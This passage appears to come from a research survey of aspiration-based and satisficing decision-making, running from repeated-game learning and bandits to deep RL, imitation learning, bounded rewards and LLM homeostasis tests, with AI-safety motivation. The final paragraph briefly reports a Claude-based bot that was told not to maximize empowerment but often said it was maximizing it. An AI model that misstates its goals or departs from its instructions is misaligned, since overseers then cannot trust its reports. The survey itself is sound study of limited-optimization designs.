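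Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, use the average of all past payoffs as the aspiration, so it adjusts more slowly as play continues. After 100 rounds, a new payoff moves the average by no more than about 0.04. If both players' averages are between 1 and 3 when they happen to cooperate, each further payoff of 3 is above their aspirations, so they keep cooperating.

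In other models, mutual defection can last. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) studies players who keep their aspirations fixed over many rounds, then adjust them toward their average payoff. An outcome with fixed actions can last only if each player gets at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. It must also be either Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, or a "protected" Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is protected because a player who deviates alone loses and helps the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore both last, and play moves toward each from some range of initial aspirations.

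The outcome also depends on whether the same players keep meeting. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vega Redondo and Palomino, 1996) studies a population whose members change partners. If dissatisfied players switch actions readily enough, there are always some cooperators, but they make up less than half the population. When a share p of possible partners cooperates, a cooperator receives 3p on average and a defector 3p + 1, so defectors have less reason to be dissatisfied. In *Matching, Repeated Game and Aspiration* (Matsui and Cho, 2008), players can stay with a partner. If the society is large and outside events rarely separate partners, almost everyone is in a long-term relationship and plays the efficient outcome.

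### How maximization comes back

These players cooperate because each one's defection soon makes the other dissatisfied. Suppose instead that Bob cooperates whatever happens. For Ann, the game is then a bandit problem with a reward of 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. While her aspiration is 3, she is content to cooperate. When a shock raises it to 3.5, she tries defecting, gets 4, and never has a reason to cooperate again.

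Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind for bandits. Their "case-based" chooser has no beliefs about probabilities and relies only on remembered cases. It scores each option by adding up, over all the times it chose that option,

payoff − H

where H is the current aspiration. An untried option scores 0, and the chooser takes the option with the highest score. Among options it has tried, this gives the same ranking as the Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule, but here the level moves. The chooser adjusts it in two ways:

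- It is "realistic": H moves part of the way toward the best average payoff that any option has produced so far.
- It is "ambitious": H either starts high or jumps a fixed amount above the best average from time to time.

Suppose options X, Y and Z always pay 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. A chooser that is only realistic might start with an aspiration of 0.1 and try Y. Y is good enough, so the aspiration rises toward 0.6 but not beyond, and the chooser never tries Z. But if the aspiration jumps to 0.7, Y's score turns negative and the untried options look better. Once the chooser tries Z, the aspiration moves toward 0.8 and Y remains unsatisfactory.

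A chooser whose aspiration is always high also fails. If its aspiration stays at 10, all three options fall far short, and it chooses each with probability inversely proportional to that option's shortfall. It chooses X about 32% of the time, Y 33% and Z 34%.

With both properties, the chooser maximizes in the long run. If there are finitely many options and their random payoffs have fixed distributions with finite variance, the share of choices that go to the best options approaches 100% with a probability that can be brought as close to 1 as desired by setting the initial aspiration high enough. The level required depends on the payoffs. With repeated jumps, the share approaches 100% with probability 1 from any initial aspiration, provided that the jumps never stop but become a vanishing share of rounds. For example, jumps in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meet this condition, with only 100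 jumps in the first 10,000 rounds.

At each step this agent only looks for something good enough, but in the long run it makes the same choices as an agent that maximizes its expected payoff. An aspiration that tracks the best result so far therefore does not prevent maximization. To keep an agent moderate, its designers would have to set the aspiration independently of how much the agent could get.

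A moving aspiration does not always lead to maximization. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studies a learner that reacts only to its latest payoff and whose aspiration moves toward the payoffs it gets. This adjustment can help by keeping the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best strategy. But the paper also finds that it causes lasting departures from maximization through "probability matching", in which the learner divides its choices according to how often each option succeeds.

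Win-stay, lose-shift produces the same effect. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and both otherwise pay 0. The player leaves the better option after 30% of tries and the worse one after 70%, so in the long run 70% of choices go to the better option. The average payoff is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for always choosing the better option. The result is the same for any aspiration above 0 and no higher than 1. The case-based chooser avoids this problem because it judges an option by all its past payoffs.

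### Satisficing learners for artificial agents

*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) adapted the method of Ray and colleagues to artificial agents with more than two actions. A dissatisfied agent picks its next action at random from all its actions. There are no shocks, so the aspiration has to start high. The agent needs to know only its own actions and payoffs.

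Their test game has N agents, each with M units to divide between a private goal and a group goal. If agent i gives uᵢ units to the group, its reward is

[(1/N) Σⱼ uⱼ − k uᵢ] / [M(1 − k)]

where k, the relative value of the private goal, lies between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all agents give everything and 0 if nobody gives anything, but each agent always does better by giving less. With two agents, one unit each and k = 2/3, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with 1 subtracted from every payoff and the result divided by 2.

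If both agents start with aspirations above 1, almost no outcome satisfies them at first, so they choose at random while their aspirations fall. The first outcome that satisfies both is usually full cooperation. In simulations with two agents and k = 0.6, the average reward stayed fairly high even with 20 units to divide. It dropped toward 0.5 with ten agents and a moderate number of units. Q-learning agents mostly learned to give nothing.

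Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, tested this algorithm, which they call the S-algorithm, in a range of two-player games. They compared it with Q-learning, with a variant called WoLF-PHC that learns faster when it is losing, and with Exp3, a low-regret bandit algorithm. In each test, both players used the same algorithm:

- In the Stag Hunt, both players get 100 if they cooperate, but a lone cooperator loses 125. Two S-agents learned to cooperate. The other algorithms settled for the safe outcome, which pays 50 each.
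- In Chicken, S-agents learned the compromise that pays 86 each, while the others usually ended up with one player yielding to the other.
- In Shapley's game, at most one player can win 100 in a round, so the players do best by taking turns. S-agents can't learn to take turns. They averaged about 33, while Q-learning and Exp3 averaged 50.

In 50 randomly generated games, S-agents settled on an outcome within about 100 rounds. The other algorithms were still changing after 15,000.

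Crandall and Goodrich proved that every two-player game has a region of aspirations from which S-agents learn a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome, with a probability that slower aspiration adjustment can bring as close to 1 as desired. However, starting with the highest possible aspirations doesn't always lead the agents to that region. In one test game, the row player can get 88 for certain, while the best joint outcome gives the row player 100 and the column player 75. If both aspirations start at 100, the row player's falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. The row player then settles for 88, which leaves the column player with at most 50.

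This theory assumes that each combination of actions always gives the same payoffs. If payoffs are random, an agent could abandon a good action after one unlucky round, as in the example of probability matching.

### Players who don't follow the rule

With a fixed aspiration of 2, a win-stay, lose-shift player does badly against someone who always defects. The player keeps returning to cooperation and averages 0.5, half of what constant defection would bring. The defector averages 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the defector would do better by cooperating. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 4, the defector's average would rise to 3.5, and exploiting the player would be the better choice.

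A falling aspiration offers some protection. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that an agent whose aspiration starts at 0 or higher in their game learns to give nothing to a group that gives nothing, with a probability that approaches 1 as λ does. The agent may fail to learn this if its aspiration falls so far that giving one unit also seems good enough. Their bound on the time before this can happen implies that an agent with ten units learns to give nothing with a probability of at least about 60% for λ = 0.99, and more than 99.99% for λ = 0.999. However, learning takes about ten times as long with the higher value.

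A cleverer opponent can exploit the way aspirations follow payoffs. For example, the S-agent might be able to guarantee itself a payoff of at least 2 by playing B, while A yields either 4 or −9, depending on the opponent. The opponent first lets the agent get 3 from B, which raises the agent's aspiration above 2, and then allows it only 2. The dissatisfied agent tries A, and the opponent makes sure it gets −9. Once the agent has settled on B again, the opponent repeats the cycle, which Crandall and Goodrich call pumping.

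Adjusting the aspiration slowly limits the damage an opponent can do. After each round, the aspiration moves toward the payoff by 1 − λ times the gap between them. Because the aspiration stays within a bounded range, the average payoff equals the average aspiration over a long run. This is the reverse of the SatisfIA planning algorithm, where the aspiration determines the average return. To keep the agent's average payoff below 2, the opponent has to keep the agent's average aspiration below 2. When the aspiration is 2, a payoff of −9 lowers it by 0.11 if λ = 0.99 but by only 0.011 if λ = 0.999. The agent is content with B as soon as its aspiration is below 2.

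But the agent may settle on the wrong action. If a third action gives a payoff of 1.8 or 1, repeated pumping can eventually lower the aspiration to 1.8 just as the agent is playing that action. The agent may then keep playing it and never get the 2 it could guarantee itself. Pumping requires an opponent who can observe the agent's aspiration and next action. WoLF-PHC observes neither, but it also learned to keep an S-agent's average payoff below 2 in this game when λ was 0.99. With λ = 0.999, the S-agent averaged more than 2.

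Crandall and Goodrich's improved algorithm, SALT, brings back the shocks and learns which ones pay off:

1. It plays at random for a while to estimate its highest payoff and the most it can guarantee itself with a single action.
2. It then follows the S-algorithm, starting with an aspiration just above the highest payoff.
3. From time to time it resets its aspiration and records the average payoff until the next reset. Over time it resets less often and favors values that have paid well.
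4. If it resets the aspiration to the guaranteed payoff or lower, it plays the guaranteeing action until the next reset.

SALT's long-run average payoff is provably close to or above the highest payoff that a single fixed action can guarantee, with high probability and whatever the other players do. The proof relies on assumptions about SALT's settings. In rock-paper-scissors, where a loss scores −1, the guarantee is only −1 because any fixed action can lose every round, although random play would average 0. In random zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, SALT lost slightly to WoLF-PHC and Exp3.

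SALT did better in games where players can gain by cooperating. In the game with the guaranteed payoff of 88, two SALT agents learned the efficient outcome, which S-agents had missed, because the column player learned to reset its aspiration to about 75 while the row player's stayed near 100. When each algorithm played against copies of itself in random games with two to six players, SALT earned the most.

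Crandall and Goodrich also simulated a population that started with equal shares of SALT, the S-algorithm, Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3. Algorithms that earned more in random two-player games became more common in the next generation, and SALT soon took over. SALT could also invade a population of Exp3 players if at least about 10% of its games were against other SALT players. Results varied in individual games; for example, Q-learning took over in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

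## From gridworlds to deep reinforcement learning and larger models

In a bandit or a small game, an agent can try every action many times. A household robot never meets most of the situations it could get into. The main proofs rest on conditions that such large problems rarely meet:

| Guarantee | What it needs | What a large problem takes away |
|---|---|---|
| A planner's average return equals its target | A correct world model, exact bounds, full observation, no cycles | All four |
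| A Q-learner with two fixed bounds approaches its target | A table, and endless tries of every action in every state | The table and most of the tries |
| A return-conditioned policy falls little short of its command | A nearly deterministic world, and enough recorded episodes with that return | Enough episodes for every return and situation |
| A planner maximizes its chance of reaching a threshold | A correct model, with the running total in the state | A table small enough to calculate |
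| A satisficing learner has constant regret in a decision process | Repeated samples of every action in every state, and a way back from every mistake | Both |

Redefining the state can restore two of the planner's four conditions, the absence of cycles and full observability. Adding a clock to the state removes cycles but multiplies the number of states by the number of steps. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can treat everything it has seen and done so far as its state. This also removes cycles, but with ten possible observations and four actions there are already about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps. The agent can only approximate the other two conditions, a correct model and exact bounds.

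### How errors in the bounds add up

Suppose an agent follows the planning algorithm, but with estimated bounds Q̂min and Q̂max. It takes V̂min and V̂max from them as usual and sets both to 0 in final states. Each estimate for an action may disagree with the estimates for the states that follow:

δmin(s,a) = E[r + V̂min(s′)] − Q̂min(s,a)

δmax(s,a) = E[r + V̂max(s′)] − Q̂max(s,a)

With exact bounds, both numbers are zero by the Bellman equation. Otherwise, when the agent takes action a at relative position λ, its expected reward plus its next aspiration misses τ(s,a) by (1 − λ)δmin + λδmax. Mixing two actions adds no further error, so without discounting the misses simply add up over the episode:

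average return − target = E[ Σₜ (1 − λₜ)δmin + λₜδmax ]

The garden robot whose values were all half the true ones illustrates the formula. With a target of 2.25, it walks at λ = 5/6. Both errors for walking are 0.5, so the first step adds 0.5. In the orchard, the robot underrates the large tree by 4 and the small one by 1, which adds 3.5 on average, but it finds the gate open only half the time. The total is therefore 0.5 + 3.5/2 = 2.25, which equals the gap between the target and the robot's true average of 4.5.

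Small errors with the same sign are the most damaging because they add up. An error of 0.05 per step moves the average by 5 over 100 steps and by 50 over 1,000. If the signs were random and independent, the typical total over 100 steps would be only about 0.5. A uniform error is nearly harmless because neighboring estimates stay consistent and only the last step contributes. If every bound is too high by 2, the average is 2 too low however long the episode lasts.

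A wrong world model can do more damage, because an error at one step can affect the estimated reward from all later steps. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with known rewards between 0 and 1, and the model moves 1% of the probability to the wrong next states. The error from each step is at most 0.01 times the number of steps remaining, so the total error is at most 49.5. In the worst case, an agent with a target of 50 could get almost any total between 0 and 100. The error is much smaller if the wrong next states are worth about the same as the right ones.

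Rescaling can't correct this drift during an episode. Hard updates can, but they give the wrong average when chance matters.

### Targets that guide deep learning

Most deep reinforcement learning work described as satisficing uses a target to make learning faster or more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) adapts the Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule to deep Q-networks. The agent still scores each action by multiplying the action's reliability by the gap between its value and an aspiration level. In a bandit problem, reliability is an action's share of past trials. A deep agent seldom sees the same state twice, so for each action it keeps three typical internal representations of states where it took that action. An action counts as more reliable if the agent took it often and recently in similar states.

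The designer sets one target for the whole episode, ℵ, and the agent works out a level for each state:

level(s) = β ℵ + (1 − β) maxₐ Q(s,a)

Here β is the fraction by which the average return over the last 100 episodes falls short of the target, kept between 0 and 1. With a target of 195, a recent average of 97.5 and a best action value of 60, β is ½ and the level is 127.5. Every action's value is below that level, so the agent explores. Once the average reaches the target, β is 0 and the level equals the highest action value. The best action then scores 0 and all others score less, so the agent explores less and favors the action with the highest return, even if that return exceeds the target.

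The first test was the pole-balancing task CartPole, which lasts up to 200 steps and gives a reward of 1 per step. The second was a navigation task with 49 final states, only one of which gave a reward of 1. Over 100 simulations, the new method on average learned CartPole faster than an ordinary deep Q-network, with or without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. When the rewarded state in the navigation task was hard to reach, the new method's average reward was about 0.8 after 100,000 episodes, a level that the network with the bonus reached after about 200,000. Both targets were at or near the maximum (195 out of 200 and 1 out of 1), so the tests don't show what the agent would do with a moderate target.

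Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, uses a good-enough level to stop early value estimates from growing too fast. Four small networks learn from the capped update

y = r + γ min{maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), B(s′) + m}

where B(s′) is a running estimate of the returns obtained from state s′ and m is a margin of 0.5. A larger network then copies their average and continues with ordinary Double Q-learning, without the cap. The finished agent is therefore a maximizer.

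The cap can't increase the variance of the value the network is trained toward. If that value would be 4 or 12 with equal probability, capping it at 8 cuts the variance from 16 to 4. It also lowers the mean from 8 to 6, which may be acceptable for a maximizer but would not be for an agent with a target return.

Çiftçi counted a run as a catastrophic failure if its return was below half the best possible. In CartPole, a standard deep Q-network failed in five of its ten runs, with an average return of 249, while the capped version failed in none of its ten, with an average of 354. Removing the cap from the first phase brought the failure rate back to 50%, so the cap seems to have caused the improvement.

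On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm and success is rare at first, every capped run got the lowest possible return, −500, while the standard network averaged −80. Çiftçi suggests that cautious updates kept the agent from exploring enough, but the experiments don't test this. The cap may also have kept the agent from learning much from its successes. A next state can count for at most half a point more than its past average, so a lucky episode that ends hundreds of points above the usual result barely changes the values of the states leading up to it.

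### Imitating people who settle for good enough

Imitation learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume instead that the demonstrator settled for an acceptable result. An aspiration here is an upper limit on a cost, such as a weighted sum of a spacecraft's distance from the landing pad and its speed. The learner knows neither the weights nor the limit.

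It can still be sure of meeting the aspiration if it does at least as well as the demonstration on every cost feature, because then its cost is no higher for any nonnegative weights. The training loss for one feature is

max{0, α(f − f_demo) + 1}

where f is the learner's result, f_demo is the demonstrator's, and 1/α is a safety margin. If the demonstrator lands 1 meter from the pad and α is 4, landing 0.9 meters away gives a loss of 0.6, and landing 0.75 meters away gives 0. Landing 0.1 meters away also gives 0. The loss thus stops rewarding improvement once the learner is ahead by the margin. This is an "at least" goal, and nothing holds the learner back from doing better. Because each demonstration has its own aspiration and the learner tries to beat them all, the pressure to improve continues until it has beaten the best ones.

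The theory also covers new demonstrations from the same source. If, for 30 of 100 demonstrations, the trained policy fails to beat the demonstration by the margin on at least one feature, the policy is acceptable for at least 70% of new demonstrations on average. The proof requires independent demonstrations and a policy class that can produce the necessary features.

In five simulated control tasks, Shah and colleagues measured how often a learner beat a demonstration on every feature, relative to how often a randomly chosen demonstration did so. The main version of their method scored between 1.03 and 2.64. T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and then maximizes it, never scored above 0.04. In CartPole, for instance, it kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had. GAIL, which trains a learner to behave indistinguishably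 from the demonstrations, scored 6.40 on one task and 0 on two others.

With human demonstrations of lunar landing, the main version had an average return of 193, compared with 173 for the people and −75 for the best of the established methods. But a method can beat the demonstrator on a list of features and still do the task badly. With computer-generated demonstrations of lunar landing, a version that learned its own cost features had the highest acceptability score, 2.24, yet its average return was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations.

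### Agents with a bounded reward

Designers can put a set point into the reward instead of giving the agent a target for its return. Beyond the set point, having more of something either lowers the reward or adds nothing to it. The agent still maximizes reward, but it has no reason to go to extremes. Experiments have tested whether standard algorithms learn to act on such rewards.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need h starts at 0.5 and grows over time until the matching event relieves it. The agent's discomfort is

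D = Σ h²

which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and its reward at each step is the fall in D. Over an episode the rewards add up to the initial discomfort minus the final one, so no behavior can earn more than 0.75. In the main task the agent also gets a reward of up to 1 for fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal within 640 steps.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that never reaches the goal still can't earn more than 0.75, while a plan that uses the reset once or twice and then solves the task earns at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts, even with discounting.

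The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned to solve a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, and they hadn't learned to press the button efficiently. In the main task they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they wandered until time had nearly run out. In two of the four settings they used the reset less often than they would have by chance. Even so, they kept their needs low and collected 93% to 96% of the maximum bounded reward.

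Metoyer suggests that a random agent already gets almost the whole bounded reward, since it resets its needs about 91 times in a full episode. Frequent small rewards for resetting then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments didn't test this explanation. They did show that a price on the reset helps:

| Setting | Runs that solved the main task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
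| Needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

A different failure appeared without any reset when the needs grew quickly. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents repeatedly picked up the key instead of solving the task, which relieved one need while the others stayed near their maximum. No agents did this at a rate of 1/160. When Metoyer replayed agents trained at a growth rate of 1/20, even their best unsuccessful episode had a negative total.

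Both failures are in learning, because the optimal policy solves the task. A bound on the reward limits what an agent can gain by ignoring its task, but the agent may ignore it anyway. All the experiments used the same algorithm with nearly the same settings, so a different learning algorithm, or more pressure to commit to an action, might avoid the problem.

### Too much food and too much drink

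Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small grid worlds around ideas from biology and economics. In one, an agent can eat as much as it likes. In another, eating too little or too much brings a penalty. In a third, the agent has to balance food and drink. The standard learners trained for a million steps in each world, with 100 repetitions, before a test of 400 steps. The table gives average scores per step, with the best of three network designs for each learner:

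| Agent | Unlimited food | Food within limits | Food and drink within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Deep Q-network | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The deep Q-network matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better, but did about as badly as random behavior when it had to stop eating in time. The rules achieved a positive score even then, so a true maximizer of this score would have done at least as well. Set points made the task much harder to learn. These are baseline runs of existing algorithms, and more careful tuning might improve the results.

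Pihlakas and Pyykkö also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini in one trial per world. It scored 19.95 with unlimited food and −92.75 with limits. *BioBlue*, a follow-up by Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), removed the grid and described everything in text, so the model no longer had to find the food. At each step the model chooses how much to consume. Its level also changes at random by a whole number between −5 and 3, so consuming one unit per step on average keeps the level steady. Each unit consumed gives a reward of 1, but if the level is more than 10 away from the target, every unit of deviation gives a reward of −10. The model receives these rewards separately, along with the full history.

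GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played ten runs of 100 steps in this world and in three others, which had, respectively, two such levels, a renewable resource, and two goods with diminishing returns. Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into a pattern, such as repeating its own earlier choices, neglecting one of two goals, or consuming more and more even as the penalties grew. The models could wait and consume nothing when that was best in the world with a single level, but had trouble doing so with two independent levels.

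The researchers identified these patterns by reading the logs, and both models were small ones from 2024. A clearly stated set point didn't reliably keep them moderate over a long run, but this may not hold for current models.

### Proposed routes to larger problems

For larger worlds, the SatisfIA team plans to start with the simplices it uses in place of exact feasibility sets. So far it has tested them only on a small grid and on random trees. In a large world, an agent could estimate each reference policy's average total from trial runs. If the total has a standard deviation of 5, then 100 runs give an average accurate to about 0.5, and 10,000 runs to about 0.05. Such averages also avoid the upward bias of taking a maximum over noisy estimates. But the agent needs them for every state it reaches, so it would still have to generalize from the states it has sampled.

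Hierarchies could shorten the plans. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a 2024 post by the team, proposes splitting a complex task into two or more levels of subtasks, as existing hierarchical learning methods do. The upper level could then treat a shopping trip as one action with a feasibility interval of 0 to 6 apples, and pass an aspiration of 2.5 apples down to the level that decides between walking and taking the bus. A plan for a year of weekly trips would have 52 steps instead of many thousands.

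The shorter plan has fewer steps over which errors can add up, but the upper level now depends on the lower one. If each trip brings home 0.1 apples too few on average, the yearly total will be 5.2 apples short on average. The upper level also has to predict the situation in which each subtask will end. That may depend on how the lower level meets its aspiration, since the robot can come home late if it takes the bus or with an empty battery if it walks. The post contains a diagram of the hierarchy, but no algorithm or experiment.

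The planning approach depends on learned world models, but these are the least developed part of the plan. In their 2026 paper on human power, Heitzig and Potham still assume a given, finite model without cycles and treat its training as a separate problem. They leave algorithms for worlds too large for exact backward calculation to a follow-up paper, and expect agents to be able to estimate the necessary averages from samples.

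Return-conditioned models have been scaled up the most. In 2022 a group at Google trained a single Decision Transformer on dozens of Atari games. Because the aim was to play well, the model predicts which returns are likely and favors high ones, rather than taking a target return from the user. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a large model would achieve a moderate return when given one as a target. The accuracy tests described earlier used much smaller models, and even those results varied widely from task to task.

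A 2025 AI Safety Camp project tested another approach to limiting optimization. The team built practical quantilizers, with a reference policy as the base distribution, and compared them with the usual method of penalizing an agent for moving away from that policy. The quantilizers did better on both tasks the team tried, one a standard reinforcement learning task and the other a language model task, but the team found few tasks with a suitable reference policy. The quantilizers limit how hard the agent optimizes, but they don't aim for a stated return.

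The SatisfIA project's work on aspirations has slowed. The last post on aspiration-based designs in Heitzig's list, from July 2024, is about the damage misaligned optimization can do. According to a profile at the Future of Life Institute, Heitzig moved on from satisficing several criteria to formalizing human power and its loss, and also works on world models. Heitzig has since recruited for an AI Safety Camp project on that subject.

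The new direction keeps the rule that programmers should write the decision procedure themselves. Heitzig doubts that anyone can verify the safety of a system whose decision-making comes from training, and gives the example of a bot built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Its written instructions were to increase human empowerment and explicitly not to maximize it, but the bot frequently told people that it was trying to maximize empowerment.
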